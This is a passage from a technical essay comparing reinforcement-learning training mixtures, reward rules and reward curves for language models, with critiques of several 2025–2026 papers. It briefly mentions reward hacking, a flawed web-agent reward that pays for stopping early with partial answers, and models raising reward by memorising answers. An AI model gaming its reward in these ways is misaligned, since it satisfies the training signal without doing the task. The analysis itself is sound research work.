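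The curve for the originals started highest and soon flattened. The curve for the variants started lowest and climbed steadily, and the combined mixture started in between. All the runs began from the same model and used the same reward rule, so the gap at the start comes from the problems. Someone ranking the mixtures by height would have favoured the originals, which gave the smallest gains on new problems:

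| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Variants written by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Originals | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Variants | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

Some of these differences are tiny. LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy has 96 problems, so the variants' one-point lead over the originals is a single problem. Each figure also comes from the checkpoint that did best on that same test, which inflates the scores of every trained model. The last column provides the strongest evidence against the originals, but its test problems resemble the variants more than the originals.

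Difficulty can also change during a run. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), three of the four training methods gave the model varying amounts of guidance from a teacher with each problem. More guidance makes a problem easier and raises the reward, so those reward curves partly reflect the guidance schedule. On a fixed validation set without guidance, all four methods reached broadly similar scores by step 1,200, although the guided methods did so sooner.

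The slope of a reward curve depends on the model's starting accuracy. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a right answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by 1 on every problem. Accuracy then rises from 0.50 to 0.73 on a problem the model solves half the time, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 on an easy one and from 0.05 to 0.13 on a hard one. The same amount of learning produces a curve three to four times as steep on the problems the model starts out solving half the time.

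Developers often deliberately choose problems that the model solves only some of the time, because these produce more groups with mixed results for GRPO to learn from. In *MintAct*, a report on Apple models that operate phones, computers and websites, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) favoured tasks that the model completed in about half of eight attempts. A mixture filtered this way is likely to have a steeper reward curve than an unfiltered one, whether or not the model generalises better.

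### The form of the reward

Two runs can also train on identical problems and have different curves because they score the answers differently. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model from Alibaba, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a set in which each answer depends on two to four linked facts. They compared three reward rules, with three seeds each:

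- Exact match: 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word, and 0 otherwise.
- Partial credit: a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference.
- Partial credit with a floor: the same score, except that a well-formed answer with no overlap gets 0.1 instead of 0.

The training columns below show one seed. The last column averages results from three seeds on seven question-answering tests, six of them from outside the training dataset. It uses the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps.

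| Reward rule | Reward at first measurement | Highest reward | Highest exact-match rate in training | Exact-match rate on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.045 | 0.216 | 21.6% | 27.1% |
| Partial credit | 0.072 | 0.314 | 21.9% | 30.5% |
| Partial credit with a floor | 0.113 | 0.358 | 20.5% | 30.7% |

At the first measurement, all three models matched the reference on 4.5 to 4.8 per cent of questions, but their rewards differed by a factor of 2.5. Part of this difference must come from partial credit, although Jayadas and colleagues attribute it to formatting alone, because the second rule gives no reward for format and still produces a higher reward than the first. The reward floor accounts for the rise from 0.072 to 0.113, as expected if about 40 per cent of answers were well formed but entirely wrong.

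The rule with the floor produced the highest reward and the lowest exact-match rate in training. The exact-match rates are too close to rank the rules on one seed, but the extra reward did not come from more exact matches. The floor did no visible harm on the tests, where the exact-match rule, which had the lowest reward curve, did worst at every seed. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact matches were so rare that in most groups all five answers scored zero, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The order of the curves therefore happened to be a fair guide to the order of the test results, but the size of the gaps between them was not, since adding the floor raised peak reward by 0.044 and test accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

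A model's score can change because it formats its answers differently, even when the scoring rule stays the same. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual model whose pooled score on the MATH benchmark rose by 34.8 points after reinforcement learning. The share of answers with the result in a box, as the scorer expected, rose from 55.2 to 91.6 per cent, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed, from 91.1 to 92.6 per cent. The higher rate of boxing accounts for 95 per cent of the gain. This doesn't prove that the model could already solve the problems whose answers it had left unboxed, because some of those answers may have been wrong or unfinished, and Raj and colleagues did not regrade them. A reward curve based on the same scoring rule would have the same ambiguity.

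Training mixtures that span several domains usually combine several scoring rules. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling (writing a correct call to an external program). Their code reward is 1 only if the program passes every test, whereas their instruction-following reward is the fraction of constraints that the answer satisfies. An answer that meets three of four constraints earns 0.75, but a program that passes three of four tests earns 0. Giving more weight to instruction following in the mixture could therefore raise the average reward even if the model did not change.

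### Domains that supply more than their share

The share of each domain in the mixture may also differ from what the developers set. Many systems train asynchronously, so the model keeps writing answers during updates, and each answer joins the queue when it is ready. A function call takes little time to write and check. A program takes longer to write and has to be run to be checked, so answers from the quicker domains are overrepresented in the queue.

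Pardinas and colleagues measured the effect. They wanted function calling to supply 10 per cent of the answers and logic puzzles 15 per cent. Among the first 2,928 completed answers, the shares were 20.5 and 5.7 per cent. They corrected this with a sampler that multiplies each domain's target share $w_d$ by

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{w_d}{n_d/N},\, 0.1,\, 10\right)$$

where $n_d$ is the number of completed answers from the domain, $N$ is the total, and the clip keeps the factor between 0.1 and 10. With the shares above, the factor is about 0.5 for function calling and 2.6 for logic, so the system would draw logic puzzles about eight times as often as function calls until the shares recovered. By step 250 the average deviation from the targets was under 0.03 percentage points. The team ran no comparison without the sampler, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

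This kind of drift distorts the reward curve directly. If 40 per cent of run B's first problems in the earlier example were easy instead of the intended 20, its starting reward would be 0.26 instead of 0.18. The curve would then fall as the mixture returned to its target, even if the model's accuracy on each type of problem stayed the same.

Length can also skew a mixture. Short attempts finish first, so the earliest updates would train mostly on short answers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem for tasks with many steps, and its remedy is to generate several batches' worth of attempts before the first update so the long ones have time to finish.

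The sampler at ServiceNow counts answers before the system discards groups with uniform scores, and discarding them shifts the mixture again. According to Raj and colleagues, a domain's effective share is proportional to its intended share times the fraction of its groups with mixed scores. If two domains have equal intended shares, and 60 per cent of groups are mixed in one and 20 per cent in the other, the first supplies 75 per cent of the data used for updates. These fractions change as the model learns, so a domain's share can rise as the model begins to solve its problems and fall once the model has mastered them. Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the mixture their model had trained on because they had not logged which groups were discarded.

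Both effects operate together in *MintAct*, where a domain's contribution is proportional to the rate at which it produces groups multiplied by the fraction of those groups with mixed outcomes. Attempts at phone and desktop tasks differed in duration by about a factor of ten. Gao, Tian and colleagues therefore fixed a quota of 32 groups from each domain in every update of 64, and paused whichever domain ran too far ahead. Because a domain whose groups all had uniform outcomes would halt training under this quota, the other domain fills the gap after a set wait, and the mixture then drifts.

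Discarding groups also changes the average reward, so two identical runs would have very different curves if one logged rewards before the filter and the other after it. If each group has four answers and each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the average is 0.90 over all groups but 0.71 over only the groups with both right and wrong answers.

### A test with 58 training runs

In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked whether training reward predicts later accuracy across different sets of training problems. They carried out 58 GRPO runs with the 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics models. They mainly wanted to choose training problems by looking inside the model. They switched off each of the larger model's 784 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and compared the damage on 50 olympiad-style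 problems with the damage on 50 trivial ones. This identified 46 heads that seemed to matter for reasoning. They then scored 17,186 problems by how strongly each one activated those heads, after correcting for length.

Seven conditions at the larger size have published rewards. Four of them each used a tenth of the problems, taken from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking or sampled at random. The fifth condition used the top tenth as ranked by 46 randomly chosen heads, and the sixth used the full set. The seventh used 1,389 olympiad problems that *LIMR* (2025) selected from a separate pool of 8,523. The first four conditions had five seeds each and the other three had three each, so this comparison uses 29 of the 58 runs. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and used the same right-or-wrong reward. The table shows accuracies as percentages, with their unweighted average in the last column.

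| Training problems | Final reward | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad selection | 0.775 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 15.4 | 46.2 |
| Middle tenth | 0.485 | 83.5 | 20.9 | 68.5 | 37.9 | 17.1 | 45.6 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 69.1 | 36.8 | 16.5 | 45.2 |
| Top tenth | 0.362 | 84.3 | 20.8 | 69.2 | 37.5 | 16.6 | 45.7 |
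| Top tenth, random heads | 0.296 | 85.7 | 20.5 | 69.7 | 37.2 | 15.8 | 45.7 |
| Bottom tenth | 0.265 | 85.8 | 22.5 | 68.6 | 38.4 | 14.9 | 46.0 |
| Full set | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 67.9 | 36.3 | 17.5 | 44.6 |

Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between training reward and downstream accuracy as −0.18 across runs and +0.03 across the seven condition means. They advise against selecting data for high training reward and say that the conditions that look worst during training may generalise best. Their example is the bottom tenth, which they describe in the text as the condition with the lowest reward, and which led on GSM8K, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

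The paper's table contradicts that description. The full set had the lowest reward (0.200 against 0.265) and the weakest results overall, coming last on Minerva, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, though first on AIME. The olympiad selection had by far the highest reward, led on MATH-500 and had the best average score, but that average was only 1.6 points above the full set's.

The correlation of +0.03 is also imprecise. With seven points, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.77. The correlation also depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. The condition means in the table give +0.78 for MATH-500, −0.24 for AIME and +0.51 for the average of all five benchmarks, which falls to +0.24 when the full set is left out. None of these figures supports a rule in either direction.

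The rewards themselves look unreliable. In 1,000 steps, a run covered roughly 1,000 problems, which is about 58 per cent of a random tenth or 5.8 per cent of the full set. Unless the order of the full set mattered, both conditions therefore trained on similar random samples from the same pool, and their curves should nearly coincide. Their final rewards were 0.470 and 0.200. This gap must come from chance or an unintended difference between the runs, and it is wider than the gap between the middle and bottom tenths.

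Where the gaps do reflect the data, difficulty and selection probably explain much of them. In tests of the untrained model, the median success rate was about 0.15 on problems in the bottom tenth and 0.30 on those in the top tenth. The olympiad selection has an advantage built into its method, for which *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) gives the formula

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

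Here $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in the $k$-th pass through the data, and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all problems in that pass. A problem whose reward follows the average exactly scores 1, and one that the model always solves scores 0. If the average rises during training, the method picks problems on which reward also rose, so the reward curve on those problems should be expected to rise.

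The accuracy differences may not hold across seeds or model sizes either. About half of the bottom tenth's two-point lead over the random sample on GSM8K comes from one of its five seeds. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) tested eight methods of selecting or reweighting problems and found no reproducible gain over uniform sampling on its main model. The methods' average scores spanned 0.97 points, while GRPO itself produced a gain of 7.76 points. In *CircuitLens*, the ranking also changed with model size, and at 1.5 billion parameters the top tenth beat the bottom tenth on MATH-500, GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

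Chen and colleagues are right that a developer would learn little from ranking these seven conditions by reward, because the runs trained on different problems and their rewards therefore measure different things. This does not show that low reward is a good sign or that high reward causes weak generalisation. Every benchmark in the study is largely mathematical, so the results are not evidence about transfer to distant domains.

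### Comparisons that hold

A fair comparison tests every model on the same problems, with the same prompt, length limit and number of attempts, and scores the answers by the same rule. Pardinas and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of each of their five sources before training and used those fixed sets to choose between mixtures. They also plotted the training reward for each domain separately, and all five curves rose. They point out that this does not rule out interference between domains, because a domain's reward might have risen further if the model had trained on that domain alone.

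Splitting reward curves by domain is not enough without a common set of problems. *BenchEvolver* used only programming problems for training and *CircuitLens* used only mathematics problems, so separate curves for each domain would have left both comparisons just as misleading.

Once the models have answered the same problems, one of them may lead in every domain, as the improved run B did in the example. Often, though, different models lead in different domains, and the ranking depends on how much weight each domain gets. If easy problems get 80 per cent of the weight, a model that scores 0.90 on easy problems and 0.20 on hard ones beats a model that scores 0.80 and 0.35, by 0.76 to 0.71. With equal weights it loses, by 0.55 to 0.575. Developers therefore need to choose the weights before they see the scores, based on what the model is for, and apply the same weights to every run.

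Raw training curves are still useful for comparing runs that share a mixture, a reward rule and a filter, such as two runs that differ only in update step size. If the realised shares also match, the mixture term in the equation above is zero, and the remaining gap reflects how well each model has learned its training tasks.

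## What equal shares do to reward and to transfer

Developers often choose a balanced mixture, which gives each domain or source an equal share of training, when they do not know which domains will matter most. If balanced runs tended to earn the highest training reward but do worse on new kinds of problem, the steepest reward curve would be a warning when it came from a balanced mixture. Testing for this pattern requires runs that start from the same model and differ only in their mixture, with a reward curve for each run, several seeds, and tests from outside the training domains.

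### Web agents trained on human and synthetic tasks

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) has the right design but lacks some measurements. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison trained agents to answer questions whose answers are spread across different web pages, such as the deadlines for every track of a conference. They started from WebExplorer-8B, an open web-browsing model, and ran GRPO for 200 steps on each of three mixtures of human-verified and synthetic tasks. The easier synthetic tasks had a working chain of links to the answer, and the harder ones had a broken chain that a program had to rebuild.

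The table gives results on 150 held-out tasks, with up to 16 rounds of browsing. The partial-credit score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra facts.

| Run | Human / easier synthetic / harder synthetic tasks | Finished | Fully correct | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.7% | 22.0% | 0.249 |
| Human-only | about 300 / 0 / 0 | 88.7% | 31.3% | 0.441 |
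| "Balanced" | 150 / 75 / 75 | 91.3% | 30.7% | 0.437 |
| "Synthetic-heavy" | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96.0% | 33.3% | 0.453 |

The labels depend on how one counts sources. The "balanced" run is half human and half synthetic, while the "synthetic-heavy" run gives equal shares to all three sources.

The three trained models got 47, 46 and 50 of the 150 tasks fully right. The standard error of each percentage is almost 4 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The order also changes with the browsing limit. With 8 rounds, the "balanced" model scored 36.0 per cent, human-only 29.3 and synthetic-heavy 28.0. The team did not publish reward curves for the individual runs or the number of seeds.

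The scores by test source show no sign that each model specialised in its own training data. The human-only model had the lowest partial-credit score on the 50 human tasks (0.362, against 0.428 for the synthetic-heavy model) and the highest on the 100 synthetic ones (0.481 against 0.466).

The models failed in somewhat different ways. Among answers that were not fully correct, the team found repetitive search loops in 41 per cent of those from both the human-only and "balanced" models, but in 25 per cent of those from the synthetic-heavy model. The synthetic-heavy model more often stopped early with a partial answer, in 39 per cent of cases against 33 per cent for the human-only model and 28 per cent for the "balanced" one. Each model garbled evidence it had already found in about a fifth of cases.

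The reward encouraged early stopping. It consisted of a correctness score between 0 and 1, plus up to 0.3 for correct format and up to 0.5 for productive tool use. A completely wrong answer could therefore earn 0.8, and one with only two of seven required items earned 1.58 out of a possible 1.8. Even if the balanced run had the highest reward, the cause might have been a flaw in the reward. The study also has no cross-domain test, since all the held-out tasks are web questions of the same general kind. It cannot show that balance leads to over-optimisation.

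### Mixed training against a single domain

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares rewards. Its reinforcement learning data has about 105,000 prompts, in shares the team describes as roughly equal: 29 per cent mathematics, 29 per cent instruction following, 22 per cent code and 20 per cent general chat. The team trained separate copies of an intermediate model on only mathematics, only instruction following, only chat, and the full mixture.

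In each of the three domains, the specialised run earned a higher training reward than the mixed run, but the mixed run did as well or better on later tests. For example, the instruction-following run and the mixed run reached similar scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as word limits. Scores on AlpacaEval, where another model judges chat answers, stayed high in the mixed run but fell in the instruction-following run as its IFEval scores rose.

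The Olmo team suggests that mixing may reduce over-optimisation and prevent some reward hacking. A simpler explanation for the lower reward is that the mixed run had trained on fewer instruction-following problems. If batches are the same size, a mixed run with 29 per cent instruction following has seen only as many of those problems by step 1,000 as the specialised run had by step 290. We would therefore expect it to earn less at the same step even if mixing had neither effect. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of instruction-following problems would help separate the two explanations.

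The AlpacaEval result is also weak evidence about transfer, because chat was part of the mixture and a judge model rewarded good chat answers directly. It shows the value of including a domain in training. Even with chat in the mixture, AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1 when the team continued training its 32-billion-parameter model on the same data from 750 to 2,300 steps, while IFEval rose from 89.0 to 93.8.

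A mixture of domains can easily beat single-domain training on average, because training on one domain can severely harm performance in others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), researchers trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model's accuracy on CountDown rose by 75.56 points and its average on other kinds of puzzle rose from 9.07 to 21.13, but its average coding score fell from 67.46 to 29.59. A mixture that avoids such a loss can have a higher average score without excelling in any domain. This may also help explain why an equal mixture of three domains beat single-domain runs by 2.7 points in *Breaking Barriers* (2025).

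Mixtures look worse when compared with the best specialist in each domain. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B models trained on several ratios of mathematics to chat consistently scored below the best specialists. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes similar gaps in models that learn to grade other models' answers in mathematics, code and safety.

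*RM-OPD* traces part of the gap to conflicting gradients. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on domain $d$ and $\lambda_d$ the weight of that domain. To first order, a training step of size $\eta$ on the mixture changes the loss on domain $e$ by

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta \left( \lambda_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d \rangle \right)$$

The first term is the domain's own progress, and the sum is the help or harm from the others. Even with equal weights, the harm can exceed the progress. Suppose four equally weighted domains have gradients of length 1. If the inner product between domain $e$'s gradient and each of the other three is −0.4, the bracket is $\tfrac14(1 - 1.2) = -0.05$, so the loss on domain $e$ rises. If the other three gradients have positive inner products with one another, the total loss still falls.

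Some developers mix domains in unequal shares. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax says it trains on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks throughout to avoid overfitting to any one domain. Early stages favour reasoning and general tasks, and later stages give more weight to coding and agent tasks.

### Equal shares against uneven ones

A stricter test of balance keeps every domain in both mixtures and changes only the proportions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *DISCO Balances the Scales* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Every run used 4,000 examples. The balanced run drew 1,000 from each of four domains: film-review classification (IMDB), mathematics, factual questions (Natural Questions) and school science questions (ARC). Each uneven run drew 3,000 from one domain and about 333 from each of the others. The table shows accuracy in per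 cent, with two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH.

| Training mixture | IMDB | GSM8K | MATH | Natural Questions | ARC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.60 | 57.94 | 23.82 | 14.90 | 47.44 | 46.74 |
| Mostly mathematics | 87.80 | 58.98 | 24.38 | 13.96 | 45.99 | 46.22 |
| Mostly IMDB | 90.90 | 56.88 | 23.54 | 13.85 | 45.90 | 46.21 |
| Mostly Natural Questions | 89.40 | 56.22 | 23.36 | 16.57 | 46.58 | 46.43 |
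| Mostly ARC | 88.80 | 55.29 | 22.46 | 14.16 | 48.29 | 45.80 |

Each uneven run did best on its main domain and worse than the balanced run on every other test. All 15 of these losses are to the same balanced run, so one lucky run could account for many of them. The averages span only 0.94 points, about as much as the irreproducible differences in *DataFlex-RL*. The balanced run's lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. If mathematics counts once instead of twice, the lead over the run with mostly Natural Questions shrinks from 0.31 to 0.12 points.

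Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct uneven data by multiplying rewards by a weight that was larger for rarer domains. One version gave a domain with share $p_d$ of the data a weight of $\log(1 + 1/p_d)$, which reduced the main domain's share of the total weight from 75 to about 50 per cent. Another used $1/p_d$, which gave every domain the same total weight. Both versions also gave extra weight to difficult problems. Averaged over the four uneven mixtures, the logarithmic version scored higher than the fully equalising one, by 47.80 to 47.33 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 27.94 to 25.58 on LLaMA3.2-1B. Extra weight does not add new problems, so full equalisation relies heavily on the 333 examples available from each rare domain.

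*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared mixtures that differed less. The unbalanced mixture had 19,000 mathematics prompts, 7,000 code prompts and 17,000 science prompts, and the balanced one had 19,000 of each. The two mixtures produced similar gains in mathematics and code. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Mistral-Small gained 25.93 points with the balanced mixture and 27.95 with the unbalanced one, a difference of about four questions. Two small Granite-4 models, however, gained more in science from the balanced mixture.

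The balanced mixture differed in more than its proportions. To reach 19,000 prompts in code and science, the IBM team added ones that its Granite-3.3 model had failed in all 16 attempts. The team also varied the format of the science prompts in the balanced mixture, and it attributes that mixture's science gains mainly to this change. Adding failed prompts may do little to balance the updates, because 12,000 extra code prompts that the model cannot solve produce almost no groups with mixed scores at first. They began to contribute only as Granite-3.3 learned to solve some of them during training.

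These studies disagree largely because they compare the balanced mixture with different alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a domain's gain grows with the square root of its share and that domains do not affect one another. Four domains with 25 per cent each then gain $4 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 2.00$ in total. One domain at 75 per cent and three at 8.3 per cent gain 1.73, or 13 per cent less, and training on a single domain gains 1.00, or half as much. For PRISM's three domains, the unbalanced mixture would gain only 2 per cent less than the balanced one. On this assumption, the balanced mixture should do much better than single-domain training, slightly better than DISCO's uneven mixtures, and about the same as PRISM's unbalanced mixture, where other differences could easily reverse the result.

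Under the same assumption, equal shares are best only if every domain responds equally and matters equally. If domain $d$ gains $c_d\sqrt{\alpha_d}$ from a share of $\alpha_d$, the total gain is highest when each share is proportional to $c_d^2$. A domain that responds twice as strongly as the others should therefore get four times the share that each of them gets.

No balanced run in these mixture comparisons had both the highest training reward and the weakest transfer. Olmo 3 provides the most direct evidence on reward, and its roughly balanced run earned less reward in each domain than the specialised runs.

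### A model with two contexts

A small mathematical model helps explain how the proportions of a mixture can change what a policy learns. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, analyse it in an appendix to their work on training agents that adapt to new environments. In each episode, the policy sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions:

| | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 |
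|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Context 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Context 1 appears with probability $\rho$. The best policy picks action 1 in context 1 and action 2 in context 2. The policy sees the two rewards as numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, and picks action 1 with probability

$$\sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ let the choice depend on the context. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ create a fixed preference for one action. How strongly the policy favours the right action in each context is given by two margins:

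$$m_1 = 0.6w_1 - 0.4w_2 + b_1 - b_2, \qquad m_2 = -0.4w_1 + 0.6w_2 - b_1 + b_2$$

Since the right action earns 0.2 more than the wrong one, the expected reward is

$$J = 0.4 + 0.2\left[\rho\,\sigma(m_1) + (1-\rho)\,\sigma(m_2)\right]$$

Chen and colleagues then follow gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. The two biases move by equal amounts in opposite directions. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the slopes of $\sigma$ at the two margins, the gap between the biases changes at the rate

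$$\frac{d(b_1 - b_2)}{dt} = 0.4\,\bigl(\rho s_1 - (1-\rho) s_2\bigr)$$

When all parameters start at zero, $s_1 = s_2 = 0.25$. If $\rho = 0.5$, the two terms cancel and the biases stay at zero, because a fixed preference for action 1 would gain as much in one context as it lost in the other. The weights grow together, and the policy learns to use the context.

If $\rho = 0.8$, the biases immediately start to favour action 1. Putting both values of $\rho$ into the equations gives these initial rates:

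| | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin, context 1 | +0.001 | +0.076 |
| Change in margin, context 2 | +0.001 | −0.074 |
| Change in expected reward | +0.00005 | +0.0023 |

The uneven run's reward initially rises 46 times as fast as the balanced run's, even though its policy is getting worse in context 2. It rises faster because the policy can gain reward quickly by always picking action 1. At $\rho = 0.8$, doing so earns 0.56, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In a balanced mixture it earns only 0.50.

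The habit of picking action 1 also slows its own correction in context 2, where the learning signal is proportional to $s_2$, the chance of picking the right action times the chance of picking the wrong one. Once the policy almost always picks action 1, it rarely samples action 2 and so rarely receives the higher reward for it there. Chen and colleagues checked the theory with 800,000 updates on batches of 128 sampled episodes. The balanced run followed the predicted course, which ends with the policy picking the right action about 98 per cent of the time in both contexts. At the end of the run at $\rho = 0.8$, the policy was still more likely to pick action 1 in both contexts.

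This collapse is long but temporary. At large times $t$, the two margins approach $\log(\rho t/125)$ and $\log((1-\rho)t/125)$. Both grow without limit, so the policy eventually makes the right choice in both contexts, though a small bias towards the more common action remains.

Limiting the size of the parameters can make the collapse permanent. Chen and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared parameters. With the cheapest parameters for any pair of margins, the penalty is

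$$\lambda\left[6.25\,(m_1+m_2)^2 + 0.05\,(m_1-m_2)^2\right]$$

A policy that uses the context equally well in both cases has $m_1 = m_2 = m$ and a penalty of $25\lambda m^2$. A policy with a fixed preference has $m_1 = -m_2 = m$ and a penalty of $0.2\lambda m^2$, 125 times smaller. Using the context incurs a larger penalty because the two contexts look so similar that the policy needs large weights to tell them apart.

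With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the team trained eleven policies, at $\rho = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$, and scored each on all eleven mixtures. The balanced policy scored 0.5693 on every mixture after the penalty was subtracted. Policies trained at 0.4 and 0.6 were almost as stable, so the shares did not have to be exactly equal. Those trained at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, strongly favoured one action in both contexts and did badly when the context that was rarer in training became common.

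A fixed habit can also limit reward on the training mixture. Always picking action 1 earns at most 0.54 at $\rho = 0.7$ and 0.56 at $\rho = 0.8$, less than the balanced policy earns on those mixtures. It beats the balanced policy only at $\rho = 0.9$, where it can earn almost 0.58. The uneven runs at 0.7 and 0.8 therefore start with steeper reward curves but level off below the reward they could reach.

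The model has only four parameters, and both contexts appear in every mixture except the two extremes. It therefore describes what happens when familiar situations become more or less common, and has no unseen domain for testing transfer.

### A case where imbalance helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that balance had the opposite effect in small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, so the model saw the right label for every example. Each example had five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the model had to say whether their sum was odd or even. A shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even.

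Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right label. In their study, "balanced" means a share of 50 per cent, where the shortcut is no better than chance. They then tested the models on 2,048 examples where the shortcut was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 seeds reached 100 per cent accuracy on these examples at some point in training.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
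|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The failures at the two ends of the table have different causes. With balanced data, the larger network never formed a strong version of the shortcut, and it did not learn the true rule either. The one-layer networks trained on uneven data got stuck on the shortcut. At 70 and 90 per cent, they were almost perfect when the shortcut worked and almost always wrong when it didn't.

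Chou and Hoang propose that a larger network learns the shortcut quickly and then has little left to learn from examples where the shortcut works. In their account, the exceptions keep producing large errors, so they dominate training and push the network towards the true rule. At 90 per cent, gradients from the exceptions in the two-layer, two-head network were on average about 17 times as large as those from the other examples. With balanced data the ratio was about 1. This evidence is correlational because they did not intervene on the gradients.

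The result also depends on the task. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network found the true rule in all ten seeds, even with balanced data. In a harder version, the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder. There, a one-layer network found the true rule in half of its seeds, and no two-layer network did so in more than 27 per cent.

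The explanation may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because a policy has to try the right answer before it can learn from it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an exception with probability $p$. In supervised training with the usual loss, the push towards the right answer is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest when the model is confidently wrong. In the two-context model, the need to try the answer first makes the push proportional to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, the factor is 0.99 for supervised training and 0.0099 for the two-context model. The exceptions that correct a supervised model may therefore have almost no influence on a model that learns only from its own attempts. GRPO has the same problem, because most groups would contain no right answer.

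### What an equal share guarantees

Equal shares do provide one firm guarantee about the reward curve. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the overall training reward is $T$, then the reward $a_d$ on a domain with share $\alpha_d$ must satisfy

$$a_d \ge 1 - \frac{1-T}{\alpha_d}$$

With four equal shares and an overall reward of 0.95, no domain can score below 0.80. If one domain has a share of only 5 per cent, its reward could be zero and the overall reward still 0.95. Equal shares therefore best protect against a high average that hides failure in one domain. This bound applies only to the training problems, and only if the realised shares match the intended ones.

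It does not show what happens in domains outside the mixture, where training can help or hurt performance. Training on CountDown alone badly damaged coding performance, but in PRISM, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code greatly improved performance in science. An earlier stage of training on text had already included science. The table shows the models' accuracy on GPQA-Diamond before reinforcement learning and at the best checkpoint afterwards.

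| Model | Before | Mathematics and code | Mathematics, code and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 29.12 | 52.86 | 51.52 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 21.04 | 34.01 | 36.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.07 | 40.91 | 41.75 |

Including science in the reinforcement learning changed the score by at most about two points. When Runwal and colleagues left science out of the earlier training stage, Granite-3.3 scored only 35.52 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and 35.69 when they added science to the reinforcement learning. On this test, the training data used before reinforcement learning mattered much more than each subject's share during it.

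Equal shares of each domain also do not ensure balance in the features that a model can exploit. Suppose four equally represented domains contain multiple-choice questions with four options, and option A is right 80 per cent of the time. A model that always picks A would score 0.80 in training but only 0.25 on new questions with evenly spread answers. To catch this before training, developers would have to check how often such simple rules succeed within each domain, as well as how many problems each domain supplies.

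## Fast reward growth as a sign of memorisation

A model can raise its training reward by memorising the answers to individual training problems. Unlike a habit such as always picking option A, which earns reward on many problems, a memorised answer helps only on its own problem. Memorising a few answers may take less time than learning a general method, so a reward curve that rises quickly and then flattens could be a sign of memorisation.

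### How a model fits individual problems

RLVR provides no worked solutions, so memorisation has to start from an answer that the model itself happens to write. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42, and only one of eight attempts reaches it, through faulty reasoning. GRPO gives every token of that attempt, including the final "42", an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. The next time the problem comes up, the model is more likely to end with 42, whatever it writes first.

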